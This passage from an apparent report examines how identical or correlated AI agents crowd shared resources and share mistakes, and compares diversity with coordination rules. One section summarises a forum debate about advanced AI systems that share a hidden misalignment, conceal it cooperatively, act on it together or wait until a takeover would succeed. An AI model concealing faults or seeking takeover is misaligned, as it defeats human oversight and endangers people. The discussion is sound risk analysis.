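The identifier's label also mattered. When the prompt presented a shared identifier as belonging to a record instead of the agent, Sol groups were unanimous 59% of the time, and Gemini agents mostly stopped taking part. When the prompt contained both a shared record identifier and a private agent identifier, agents of both models relied on the private one, and losses stayed near those of groups with only private identifiers. Developers of systems in which many agents work on one record may therefore be able to keep the shared identifier and add a private one.

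Using several reasoning models might not help if they read a shared identifier the same way. On the 64 test identifiers, Sol and the Gemini models gave the same answer in 91–95% of cases for targets of one third or lower, compared with 53% expected by chance. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed these models. Of the 89 predictions they fixed before collecting the data, 21 failed, including those about counters, so the models' use of identifiers is predictable in only some formats.

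Random choice also matters for oversight. When researchers asked the models to pick a small share of customer requests at random for human review, the models chose either predictably or too rarely. But they closely followed random numbers when the researchers supplied them.

### Asking for a less obvious answer

A user who wants something original might tell the model to avoid the obvious answer. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes how Cody Collier tested this instruction in an experiment that put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and collected 127,918 answers. Asked for a book that would change the reader's life, the models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. They recommended computer science in 90% of answers about what to study. When Collier told them to avoid the obvious answer, they switched to the same second answer.

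For example, suppose 80% of answers name one book, 15% name a second, and 5% are scattered among others. If every model rules out the first book and otherwise keeps its preferences, the second book's share rises to 0.15/0.20, or 75%. The instruction replaces the favourite without spreading the answers much, just as the shared warning on the two simulated roads sent nearly every driver to the same road.

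Collier ran the experiment alone, using the models without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) or any memory of earlier conversations, so people using ordinary chatbots may see more variety. According to Neely, an independent recount of the data produced slightly different figures but the same pattern.

Some of this agreement is probably harmless. An index fund was the choice in 98% of the answers that named somewhere to put $10,000, and that may be reasonable advice for most savers. Repeating the advice to study computer science is riskier, because the degree is worth less to each graduate if too many graduates compete for the same jobs.

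Collier found that adding a random number to choose with, or specific details about the user's situation, did change the answers. Both are private inputs, but only the details can also make the advice fit the user better. However, the details make copies answer differently only to the extent that their users differ. A thousand students who describe the same grades and interests may still all be told to study computer science.

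## Mixing models, personas and training methods

Giving each copy a private number makes the copies differ in one decision, and some models ignore the number. Operators can instead make the agents differ permanently by running them on different models, giving them different personas or training them separately. These differences reduce wear on a shared environment only if they make the agents' choices less correlated.

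### Different developers, similar mistakes

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one from Stanford's Helm project (71 models, 14,042 questions) and one from the model-hosting site Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched.

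When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The wrong answers of a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, matched more than 99.8% of the time.

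Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict these matches. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate is 62% if they come from the same company, and 74% if they come from different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds five percentage points, while sharing a developer adds seven and sharing a base architecture adds eight.

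The tests themselves may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes. Accurate models get few questions wrong, and those few may include questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. An error in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they had made the same mistake.

The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, which is roughly the share expected from five or six firms ranking at random. Some of this overlap is harmless, since every firm should turn down an unsuitable applicant.

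The number of vendors is a poor guide to the number of independent agents. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors, measured against the majority view of 100 people, had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The correlation for pairs from the same developer was about 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Keeping only the best model from each developer reduced the equivalent number of independent judges to 1.9.

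Difficult questions explain only part of this. Across three sets of questions, nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, while ten human answers per question, drawn at random from the 100, were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8. Adding more models doesn't help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

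Measuring the overlap between models' errors is a better way to choose a panel. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with judges that ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy but whose errors overlapped less. In all eight cases, the panel's errors became more varied, by 25–56% on one measure, and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so some of the gain may be luck.

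### What mixed teams gain

Mixing models can still help. Bertalanič and Fortuna built teams from three small models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and let the agents discuss their answers. They estimated the ceiling that each kind of team's effective number of agents would approach as the team grew. On three tests, the ceiling was about 1.2, 1.8 and 1.2 for teams using only Alibaba's Qwen, and 1.9, 2.9 and 1.8 for mixed teams. Mixed teams therefore had a higher ceiling than Qwen-only teams, but they did not escape it, as the abstract claims. On the third test, teams using only Meta's or only Mistral's model also had a ceiling of about 1.8, so mixing gave no advantage over them.

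*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in accuracy. Its agents also ran on three small models and voted on the answers to seven tests. Teams of copies reached 65.5% at best, and teams that mixed the three models reached 71.5%. When the agents in a mixed team also had different personas, the best result was 76.9%. Two agents with different models and personas scored slightly higher than 16 copies.

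The figure for copies is an average over teams running on each of the three models, including the weakest, so a mixed team can beat it without beating the best uniform team. Kohli used a harder test, comparing a panel with its best single member. The panel scored 72.0% against the best member's 71.8% on one set of questions, but 77.7% against 84.2% on another and 88.7% against 91.2% on a third. Mixing can reduce accuracy when the weaker members outvote the strongest, although an operator may not know in advance which member is strongest.

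Two models from one developer can also complement each other. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each of eight agents a small piece of a hidden national flag and let them exchange guesses about the country. Teams that mixed OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams using only one of them. Working alone, the two models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag could not contain that piece.

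Other results are mixed or hard to interpret. In *AgentFugue* (2026), teams improved as agents running on different models joined, but the new agents may simply have been stronger. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that diversity often made its teams less accurate.

### Personas, prompts and temperature

A persona is an instruction to play a part, such as "You are a careful logician". It takes very little effort to add, because all the agents can run on the same model. Yang and colleagues tested personas and mixed models separately and together. They also measured how much the agents' written reasoning varied on a set of school science questions. Their measure uses embeddings of the texts. It equals 1 when all the embeddings point in the same direction and rises towards the number of agents as they diverge.

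| Voting teams | Variety of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas alone increased the variety of the text about three times as much as mixing models did, but they raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models. This suggests that the personas changed how the agents explained their answers more than which answers they gave. However, accuracy could also stay the same if the agents gave new answers that were no better than the old ones.

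Ordinary changes to the prompt had even less effect on correlation. When Kohli rephrased the prompt or reversed the order of the possible answers, the nine judges were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. None of these prompts asked for variety. Prompts that do ask for it have sometimes spread out a model's answers and sometimes moved them all to the same second choice.

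Raising the temperature also does little at moderate settings. An increase from 0 to 0.5 left Kohli's panel at 2.2 effective judges. A higher temperature doesn't change which answer a model is most likely to give. Suppose a model is 58 times as likely to give one single-word answer as another at a temperature of 1. At 1.5, it is still 58^(1/1.5), or about 15, times as likely to give that answer, and gives it 94% of the time. Settings that high lowered the correlation in the simulated prediction market, but they also reduced accuracy.

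Giving different models different roles may help people who write with AI. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with either Claude or ChatGPT, or with both. For writers who had both, each assistant had its own role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the logic.

The average similarity between different writers' ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Using one assistant or two improved the essays by similar amounts, but people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused. The experiment changed the models and the roles together, so it can't separate their effects.

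### When the members of a team read one another's work

Agents with different personas may start with different opinions but lose those differences in discussion. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds of team in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. In the first, one agent wrote code and four reviewed it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability. In the second, four evaluators scored job applicants. In the third, three reviewers scored scientific papers, one agent summarised the discussion, and another replied as the author. In the basic version of each team, all the agents ran on the same model but had different personas. The teams worked for five rounds.

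The researchers tracked three changes in the agents' scores:

- *Conformity* means that the scores move closer together.
- *Polarization* means that the average score moves towards either end of the scale.
- *Inertia* means that the average changes less from each round to the next.

All three changes occurred in every kind of team. In most settings, the variance of the scores fell by half or more. A good discussion should also bring opinions together and then settle, so these changes are not harmful in themselves.

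The teams' decisions provide better evidence of harm. Discussion cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but some types of flaw became more common in code that the reviewers considered ready to use. When the researchers gave one hiring evaluator biased instructions for two rounds, the others adopted the bias and kept it after the instructions were removed. In peer review, the gap between research fields' average scores widened.

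As one remedy, Ganesh and colleagues repeated every run with ten random seeds, which changed the scores and details of the code but not the harmful patterns. As another, they mixed models from different developers, but the same harms persisted. They conclude that sampling produces only superficial variety and that different model families share many blind spots.

Their mixed teams were a limited test, however. In coding and peer review, the researchers assigned a model to each role, so all the reviewers in a team still ran on the same model. Only the hiring teams had a different model for each evaluator, and there the harm began with a deliberately biased agent that influenced the rest. Even where harm persisted, mixing models could have reduced it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, mixed-model teams kept their advantage over teams of copies through four rounds of debate, reaching 71.3% at best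 compared with 65.5%.

### Training for variety

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, whose formula shows how preference training narrows a model's answers, also proposes a way to preserve variety. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model both favours answers the original model was likely to give and discourages the new model from concentrating on a few of them. The proposed method weights these two effects separately. The formula for the odds of one answer over another stays the same, except that α, the weight on keeping answers spread out, replaces λ, the weight of the usual penalty. With α = 1, an answer that 60% of raters prefer appears 60% of the time, instead of the 98% that standard training can produce. The paper reports more varied text and better accuracy on hard problems when the model gets many attempts. However, a single attempt more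 often gives the less popular answer, in this example 40% of the time instead of 2%.

Developers could also train separate models that are less likely to fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines the limits of this approach mathematically. In its example, k employers each use their own model to screen applicants, but all the models are trained on the same records. A qualified applicant is shut out only if all k models wrongly reject them. The paper analyzes how small the chance of this can be.

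Training models again on the same data can't fix mistakes caused by information missing from that data. If a group makes up one in 1,000 applicants, a dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and all the models trained on it may then reject the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, whatever the learning method, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail.

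Mistakes can also come from random choices made during training, and then fresh random choices do help. The proof requires a training method that is nearly *replicable*, which means that with the same random choices it will usually make the same prediction about an applicant even if it learns from a different sample of records. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about the applicant, and let ρ here be the chance that the prediction changes with the sample. If q is below one half, then

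Chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, the bound is 0.24% for at least 90% of samples. If all five employers used one model, the chance would average 10%.

Replicable training needs a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues usually favour giving each model a separate dataset. Five models would then all be wrong with probability q⁵, or 0.001% in this example. This takes five times as much data, and splitting a fixed dataset instead makes each model less accurate. But for some problems, two models trained on separate halves have a better guarantee against a joint mistake than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

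These theorems are about programs that give yes-or-no answers, and the paper does not test them on language models. Developers who train on much of the same web text would also find it hard to obtain independent datasets. More importantly for crowded environments, the theorems are about models making errors together, and models can overload the same server even when all of them are right.

### Varied answers and varied actions

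Agents crowd a server if they all send their requests to it, even if they explain the choice differently. In Ezaki and colleagues' two-server experiment, a team that mixed the four models that nearly always chose server A would have crowded it just as copies of a single model did. In the simulated freight market, mixing models from different developers made no clear difference.

Adding more models spreads the load slowly, even when their preferences are unrelated. Suppose 100 agents choose between two servers that can each handle 60 requests. Each model runs an equal share of the agents, and all its copies choose the same server. The models choose independently and are equally likely to pick either server.

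| Number of models | Rounds with an overloaded server |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 100 (one for each agent) | 3.5% |

Ten unrelated models still overload a server in about a third of rounds, because each moves ten requests at once. Real models are less independent than these ten. Giving each of the 100 agents its own random number would produce the last row's result with a single model, if the model used the number.

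A mixture works better when its models reliably choose different options. If half the agents run on a model that always chooses the first server and half on one that always chooses the second, each server receives exactly 50 requests. The operator has to match the number of agents on each model to the servers' capacities, and each model has to keep choosing the same server. If an update made the second model choose the first server too, that server would receive all 100 requests.

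## When added diversity does harm

Differences among agents can also make crowding worse. The partial rule that spread Haiku agents across two servers sent too many Luna agents to the smaller one. On roads shared with people, agents bore most of the delay once they were a large majority. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, claims more broadly that mixing different models raises the risk of overload when a resource is scarce.

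Johnson had in mind small devices that can't rely on the internet, such as monitors and pumps in a hospital ward that share a wireless channel. In every round, seven agents each decide whether to try to use a resource that has room for C of them, with C between one and six. The agents don't know C or how many agents there are. Each runs on a small, old language model, such as GPT-2, and sees only a string of digits such as "3,1,2,4," that records how many agents tried in recent rounds.

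The model predicts the next digit. Separate code, which does know C, adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The total, P, is the model's forecast of the chance that demand will stay within capacity. Then

Probability that the agent tries = dP + (1 − d)(1 − P)

where d is the agent's disposition. If P is 0.2, an agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and tries 20% of the time, while an agent with d = 0 does the opposite and tries 80% of the time. If demand stays within C, agents that tried gain a point and the rest lose one. If it exceeds C, agents that held back gain the point and those that tried lose one.

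Johnson compared five populations. In some, the agents learned by adjusting d. In one, they could also form groups with agents of similar disposition.

| Population | Source of the result | Overload when capacity is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with probability C/7 | Calculation | Least |
| Different models | Simulation | Second least |
| Different models that learn and form groups | Simulation | Middle |
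| Different models that learn | Simulation | Second most |
| Identical models that learn | Calculation | Most |

The order changes when capacity reaches about half the population, and this was also true with 11 and 15 agents. When the resource has room for more than about 60% of the agents, the two populations that combine different models with learning almost never overload it.

Johnson explains the turning point by the size of the groups. The seven agents typically settle into a bloc of three that follows the forecast, an opposing bloc of three, and a loner. Four places can hold one bloc and the loner, but two can't hold even one bloc. The agents sorted themselves by disposition more than by model family. For example, one of the two OPT models joined the bloc of Pythia models instead of grouping with the other OPT model.

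The ability to form groups had opposite effects on either side of the turning point. With 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there were six places and raised it by 8.9 points when there were ten.

### What the comparison leaves out

The claim that diversity raises overload depends on a comparison with the coin tosses. But among the populations that learn, identical models did worse than different ones when capacity was scarce. The coin tosses also use the ratio C/7, which none of the agents knows. Johnson advises a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging stations to "run identical cheap firmware", but this would work only if the firmware randomised at the right rate, because vehicles following the same fixed rule could all arrive together.

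The turning point may depend largely on how often the agents try, regardless of how varied they are. Suppose seven independent agents each toss a fair coin and ignore capacity.

| Places | Overload with coins set to C/7 | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The column with the better results switches between three and four places, again at about half the population, although the agents in both columns are equally independent. The group-forming agents resembled the fair coins. When there was only one place, they overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds, but they rarely overloaded the largest capacities. When places were plentiful, only three or four agents tried in a typical round, so overload was low partly because some places went unused.

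Diversity among agents usually helps by making demand steadier, but steady demand helps only if it stays within capacity. If four agents try to use a resource in every round and it has only two places, it overloads every time.

Johnson reports that some individuals profit while the system fails. When only one place was available, the group-forming agents that followed the forecast won 84% of rounds. They probably won most of those rounds by staying away, because an agent that expects no room usually holds back, and holding back scores a point during an overload. A vehicle that scores this way does not charge its battery.

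### The trait that agents share

Two equally uniform groups can place very different demands on a resource. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* tested this with groups of three agents and a single place. Unlike the devices in the previous experiment, these agents knew both the size of their group and the number of places. Their prompts gave all three members of a group the same personality.

| Personality given to all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
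|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Contrarian, does the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Trend-follower, expects patterns to repeat | 81% |
| Optimist, expects the bar not to be crowded | 89% |

If three agents each independently requested the place with probability one third, they would overload it in 26% of rounds. With probability one half, they would overload it in 50%. The cautious groups therefore did about as well as agents choosing at random with probability one third, and the optimists did far worse.

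The optimists caused overload mostly because their shared personality led them all to ask too often. On a measure of diversity that runs from 1 for identical sequences of choices to 3 for unrelated ones, every group scored at least 2.88, so the agents' choices within a group were barely correlated from round to round. Three independent agents that each ask 80% of the time would overload a single place in 90% of rounds. Under this independent-choice benchmark, almost none of the optimists' overload counts as an effect of correlation.

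Variety can make a good group worse. If three cautious agents each ask 30% of the time, independently of one another, they overload the place in 22% of rounds. Replacing one of them with an optimist that asks 80% of the time makes the group more diverse but raises the overload rate to 43%.

The experiment can't separate the effect of personality from that of model size, because all the uniform groups ran on large models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same prompts might affect smaller models differently. In another comparison, with four agents and two places, large models produced overloads in 72.5% of rounds and small ones in 53.8%, but those runs may also have differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness. "Uniform" refers only to personality, so the agents in a uniform group may have run on different models.

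The researchers sorted 154 agents from all their runs into three behavioural types.

| Type | Share of agents | How often they asked | Average longest wait for a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% of rounds | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% of rounds | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% of rounds | 74 rounds |

The sorting method had to produce three types, so the number of types is not a finding. The link between type and personality is more informative. Nearly three-quarters of optimists and trend-followers became opportunistic. So did about half of the contrarians, though telling agents to be contrarian might have seemed a good way to add variety. Most cautious agents became conservative. Three conservative agents never obtained the place in 100 rounds, so the overload rate can be low even when some agents never get access.

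### The case for a single algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture mainly in hiring, where its critics have focused. Even when firms share an algorithm, an applicant whom one firm rejects can be hired by another, contrary to the best-known objection to monoculture. Once the first firm hires its favourite, the next firm takes the runner-up. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

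A single biased algorithm might shut out a whole social group, while 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can exclude people without any such bias, since someone can come second on every firm's list and still get no job. The risk of excluding a whole group depends on the algorithms available. A shared algorithm is sure to exclude a group if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom. If none does, a shared algorithm is sure not to exclude a group, but a mixture still might.

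The same people can stay unemployed year after year even when firms rank applicants differently, a problem that critics also worry a shared algorithm would cause. Suppose one firm prefers Ann to Ben to Cal, another prefers Cal to Ben to Ann, and each hires one person. They hire Ann and Cal. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire Ann and Cal again, and Ben still has no job.

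Another objection to a shared algorithm is that applicants have less control over their prospects if they can't try a different one. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared algorithm can reward things people can change, such as education. Separate algorithms reward people for sending more applications, which favours those with more money. A single test gives everyone the same test to game, but with many tests an applicant can pick one firm and game its test. Averaging the tests into a single score would reduce the benefit of gaming any one of them.

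Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Separate evaluators with independent errors provide more information together than one evaluator does. However, real evaluators share many errors, and a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom its rivals overlook. The separate evaluations can also be combined into an *ensemble*, a single algorithm that averages them. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate evaluations did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary evaluation did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that an ensemble may be impractical, because someone would have to collect every firm's judgement about every candidate.

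The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is about exploration. If a good option does badly early on by chance, people who share all their information may abandon it and never learn that it was better. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make this mistake. If each group has a 20% chance of settling on the worse option, five fully independent groups will all do so about once in 3,000 attempts. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people using a shared record fail to identify the better of two options more often than people using separate records.

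They reply that search engines and other platforms already try out less promising results to learn about them, and that users who ignore recommendations also supply information. They also argue that firms have to explore when hiring because they can't all employ the same person. In their hiring simulations, separate algorithms learned more than an ordinary shared one, but an ensemble identified the best candidates about as well as separate algorithms did and produced better hires along the way.

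### When a choice doesn't remove the option

Much of this defence depends on a hire removing the candidate from the pool, so that two employers with identical rankings hire different people. Hedden and Raghavan note that loans and college places work in roughly the same way, but that film awards don't, because every jury can honour the same actor.

Copies that choose a server at the same moment, however, can't see that a place has been taken, so they all ask for it while places elsewhere stay empty, as in the two-server experiment. The argument that the same number of people miss out under either system fails here because it assumes every place gets filled. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that something similar can happen in hiring if several firms pursue the same candidates and some searches fail.

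When one firm hires a candidate, the next firm becomes more likely to choose someone else. But in a falling stock market, on the public wiki and in the training data for new models, one agent's choice makes later agents more likely to repeat it, so a small shared preference can grow.

Competition may not correct this, because agents may not respond to the incentive to act differently. A firm can profit by hiring differently from its rivals, and Hedden and Raghavan expect that, for the same reason, drug companies will avoid concentrating on one compound. But on the simulated roads, almost no agent left the jam, although leaving would have saved time.

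An ensemble improves a shared judgement, which helps when the aim is to find the best candidate. It doesn't solve the problem of many agents acting the same way, because even a better forecast fails once everyone acts on it, as in the El Farol bar problem.

The freight market that showed live capacity is closer to the hiring model, because later agents could see which carriers still had room. The case for monoculture is therefore strongest where agents choose one after another, each choice visibly uses up an option, and the remaining options are nearly as good.

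### Copies share good conduct as well as faults

So far, sameness has mattered mostly because copies share mistakes or preferences, but they should also share good behaviour. This is part of Evan Hubinger's argument in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), a forum post about a future in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable. Hubinger asks whether the AI systems of that time will be similar in their *alignment*, meaning how well their goals match what people intend.

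Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be similar to one another, mainly for economic reasons. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing model or adapt one slightly. Rivals that train their own will probably imitate a method that already works, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will also use each generation of models to help build the next, which may pass on both good and bad traits.

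If this is right, advanced systems will probably be either nearly all well aligned or nearly all badly aligned. Hubinger also expects similar systems to cooperate easily, which would reduce the risk of conflict between them. But if they share a hidden fault, they could cooperate to conceal it and then all act on it at once, so people might get no warning from a smaller failure. The alignment of the first advanced system would therefore matter a great deal.

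In the replies to Hubinger, one commenter objected that developers could start from the same algorithm but fine-tune models on different data for different tasks, which could change their alignment. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a very general model mostly determines which task it performs and leaves its underlying goals intact. If Hubinger is right, fine-tuning one model into a hundred specialised versions could make them look diverse while they still share the same fault.

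The same commenter doubted that similar systems would get along, because people have very similar brains and still fail to reach agreements. Even exact copies can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. The simultaneous betrayals in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma support this objection, at least for current models.

Commenters also disagreed about whether there would be warnings. One expected many if capabilities grow gradually, and put the chance of a failure that caused real but minor damage at 95%, provided nobody had solved the problem by then. The same person put the chance of a failed attempt to take over the world at only 20%. Others thought a system able to judge its own strength might wait until it could succeed.

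Historical examples support both expectations about similarity. A commenter pointed out that rival air forces used much the same kinds of aircraft in each world war. Another replied that the Manhattan Project developed two atomic bomb designs because its scientists weren't sure which would work, and both did. A further reply described a future with many specialised systems, built in different ways, in which a failure of any one could make people suspicious of the rest. That would be an advantage of variety, because one system's failure could warn people while they can still check the others.

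### One fault everywhere or several faults somewhere

Variety makes it less likely that every agent has the same fault, but more likely that some agent has one. Suppose each independently developed model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. If all the agents use one model, there is a 5% chance that all of them are faulty. If they use four models, that chance falls to less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one model is faulty rises to 19%. On average, 5% of agents are faulty in both cases. Real models share many errors, so the chance that all four are faulty would be higher than calculated here.

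Whether adding models makes a system safer depends on how much damage a few faulty agents can do. If each agent trades a small amount of money, using more models is safer because it limits how many agents can fail together. In Kohli's simulated market, for example, one provider's mistake did far less damage when there were ten equal providers than when one dominated. But if a single faulty agent can leak a password or corrupt a shared database, adding models adds ways to fail. In the hiring teams that Ganesh and colleagues studied, one evaluator with biased instructions was enough to spread the bias to the rest.

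Copies of one model are easier to test than a mix of models. A tester needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 requests, so testing five models equally well takes about 15,000. If the tester divides the original 3,000 among the five, the chance of catching the fault in the one model that has it drops to 45%. Five models also form ten different pairs, and some problems appear only when two particular models interact. Copies need group tests too, since large groups can settle on a word that a single copy would not choose, but the tester has only one model to study.

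Discrimination is also easier to trace when firms all use one algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan note that in a monoculture, hiring outcomes follow directly from one ranking, which investigators can examine and correct. With many algorithms, outcomes also depend on how the rankings combine and which firm hires first. A group could end up with few jobs even though no single algorithm looks especially unfair.

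Users may find identical agents more predictable, but those agents also share a reputation. In its guidance on Claude's behaviour, Anthropic describes the model as being in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people. A lie that seems justified in one conversation could damage trust in Claude everywhere. This gives the developer a strong reason to fix bad behaviour, since customers can't treat it as one agent's lapse. In a mixed population, users have to learn which agents to trust, but one agent's failure damages trust in the others less.

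Sameness also makes it easier to agree on conventions. In the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies rewarded for matching matched much more often than people did. This helps agents that need to choose a common file format or a name for a shared folder. It also helps sellers match one another's prices at their customers' expense, and identical agents that check one another's work may overlook the same mistake. An operator may therefore want to use copies of one model for a task that requires a common standard, and different models to audit the result.

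Whether variety is fair depends on what the agents are deciding. Suppose a bank uses two models that disagree about 20% of loan applications and assigns each application to one of them at random. Two applicants with identical finances will then get different decisions 10% of the time, which is unfair. A single model that gives both the same answer would treat them consistently, though it might be wrong about both. Random differences are easier to defend when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness then requires giving everyone an equal chance. For example, if two equally urgent jobs compete for one place on a server, a lottery between them treats both users fairly.

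## Coordination rules as an alternative to diversity

A lottery can settle which of two jobs gets the last place on a server, but someone has to run it. When every agent draws its own random number instead, chance leaves some places empty. Suppose 100 agents choose between two servers that can each handle exactly 50 requests. If each agent tosses a coin, one server usually gets too many requests, and on average about four go unserved. Assigning 50 agents to each server would serve all 100 requests. For the same reason, private random numbers could not reliably get all eight jobs done in the two-server experiment.

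When N agents choose at random, each using private random numbers, and there is just enough capacity for all of them, a fraction of about 0.4/√N goes unserved. That is 4% of 100 agents and 0.4% of 10,000, and a little spare capacity reduces it further. Assignment therefore improves most on random choice when the group is small and capacity is tight.

When agents each need several things at once, a bad rule can stop all of them. *DPBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on a classic puzzle in which philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each needs two forks to eat. If they all take the left fork first, each holds one fork and nobody eats. Random choices, giving agents different instructions, or messages that settle who does what can break the deadlock. So can a single rule under which the forks are numbered and everyone picks up the lower-numbered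 one first. The philosopher between the last fork and the first then starts on the opposite side from the rest.

### Queues, reservations and quotas

Assignment doesn't require a central planner. The main devices differ in what someone has to know and who has to obey.

| Device | Information | Trust | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | Order of arrival | Little | Control of the service |
| Reservation | Places free at each time | Holders use or release their places | Power to refuse anyone without one |
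| Quota or rate limit | Who is sending each request | One user doesn't pose as many | Power to reject requests |
| Price that rises with demand | Current load | Agents respond to the price | Power to charge |
| Shared forum | Other agents' plans | Agents keep their agreements | None, so agreements may not hold |
| Central allocator | All requests and capacities | The allocator is competent and impartial | Power to bind every agent |

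A queue would have prevented the retries by the 1,000 scheduled jobs. A service that handles 200 requests a second could have queued them all and finished them in five seconds. A queue also removes the advantage of sending 30 requests a second, as long as repeated requests don't get extra places.

However, first come, first served works badly when jobs vary in length. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that one request to an AI service may need a short answer while another produces thousands of words and calls several tools. If a ten-minute job arrives just before ten one-second jobs, the 11 jobs finish after 605 seconds on average. Running the short jobs first cuts the average to about 60 seconds and delays the long job by only ten seconds.

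*AgentRM* (2026) uses three queues, with people's messages first, tasks that agents start second and background work last. Long tasks move to lower queues, but the scheduler periodically moves them back up so that they eventually finish. Every five seconds, it also checks for stalled agents that have held a place for more than 30 seconds, and frees the place if they don't recover.

*SAGA* (2026) ranks customers by urgency, adding up the following ratio over each customer's tasks:

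Urgency of a task = work remaining / time until its deadline

A task that needs one minute of computing scores 0.5 if it is due in two minutes and 0.1 if it is due in ten. If customers set their own deadlines, this scoring gives them a reason to claim earlier deadlines than they need, so the operator needs a way to check deadlines or charge for early ones.

Reservations settle who goes when before anyone sends a request, but an unused reservation wastes a slot. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) limited this waste in a simulated clinic by letting each agent hold at most four appointments at once, each for up to 15 minutes before booking it.

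Quotas matter for agents because one request can set off many more. If an agent starts five helpers, each of those starts five more, and each of those starts another five, 156 agents work on the request. With a limit of two helpers each, the total is 15. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends limits on the number of helpers and levels, as well as on text, time and money. A fixed quota wastes capacity when its owner is idle, so *AgentRM* lends idle capacity to lower-priority work. Quotas also require knowing who is making each request. A limit on each internet address would probably have done little against the scraping of GitHub from more than 600,000 addresses.

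### Prices that rise with demand

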